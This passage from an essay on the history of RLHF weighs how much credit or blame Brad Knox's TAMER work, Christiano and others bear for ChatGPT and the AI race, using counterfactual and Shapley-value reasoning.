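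Nielsen's general argument is also in tension with his use of RLHF as an example. If companies do alignment work because it is profitable, they would have developed RLHF once they had language models to sell. In that case, early safety researchers made it arrive sooner but did not cause everything that followed. Nielsen's argument gives people who worry about AI a good reason to leave commercially useful alignment work to companies, but a weaker reason to hold the developers of RLHF responsible for the whole race.

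### Does Knox share the blame?

If interactive-learning researchers share the credit for RLHF, they might also share the blame. In his Future of Life Institute profile, *Brad Knox*, Knox writes that his dissertation "pioneered" RLHF, and that he ended his defence of it by pointing out that the approach could help people teach AI to align with their interests. He says he was also thinking about alignment in his next job, at MIT, though not explicitly about existential risk. He now works on alignment because he fears what misaligned AI could do.

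These recollections come from someone explaining his concern about AI risk, and the TAMER papers mostly gave practical reasons for the work. But the recollections fit the 2008 paper's remark that the right behaviour for a system sometimes depends on what a particular person wants. Knox's claim to have pioneered RLHF is fair if it means that he was early to train a model of human approval and use it to guide a system.

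At least one textbook author, Lambert, now begins the story in the same place. In a talk based on his book, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026), he starts his list of "RLHF before language models" with TAMER and goes straight on to the 2017 experiment, leaving out Akrour and colleagues, whose approach the 2017 team said it was following. Nielsen, who is concerned with the harm, traces RLHF to Christiano and doesn't mention Knox. Short histories have to leave people out, but where they start shouldn't decide who gets the credit or the blame.

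TAMER probably did little to bring ChatGPT forward, as measured by the simple difference, because Christiano had been writing about learning from human judgements since 2015 and the 2017 team could draw on several earlier methods. If the groups in Texas, France and Germany had each published enough to save that team the same six months of work, removing any one group would have changed nothing, so each would get a simple difference of zero. Under the Shapley value, each would get credit for two months and blame for two months' worth of any harm that followed.

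Knox's causal contribution doesn't make him blameworthy, because in 2008 there was no chatbot industry to speed up. Someone who opposed the work then because it might start a race between Google and Microsoft would have been guessing. We can follow the causes much further back without finding anyone to blame. In his lecture on preferences, Lambert traces the idea of weighing outcomes by their probability to a French book on logic from 1662, and the Bradley-Terry model to 1952.

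Scientists credit a discovery to whoever made it first, whether or not that person foresaw how others would use it. Blame has no exact counterpart to this kind of credit. Knox can claim to have pioneered part of RLHF without accepting responsibility for what companies did with it 14 years later.

Moral praise should follow the same rule as blame. If Knox escapes blame for the race because he couldn't foresee it, he can't take moral credit for the particular benefits of ChatGPT, which he couldn't foresee either. He can take credit for trying to make machines that ordinary people could teach. Christiano and Amodei foresaw more, having thought carefully about what advanced AI might do, and they expected RLHF to help make it safer. They therefore have a stronger claim to praise for any safety gains, and less of an excuse if the work did more harm than they should have expected.
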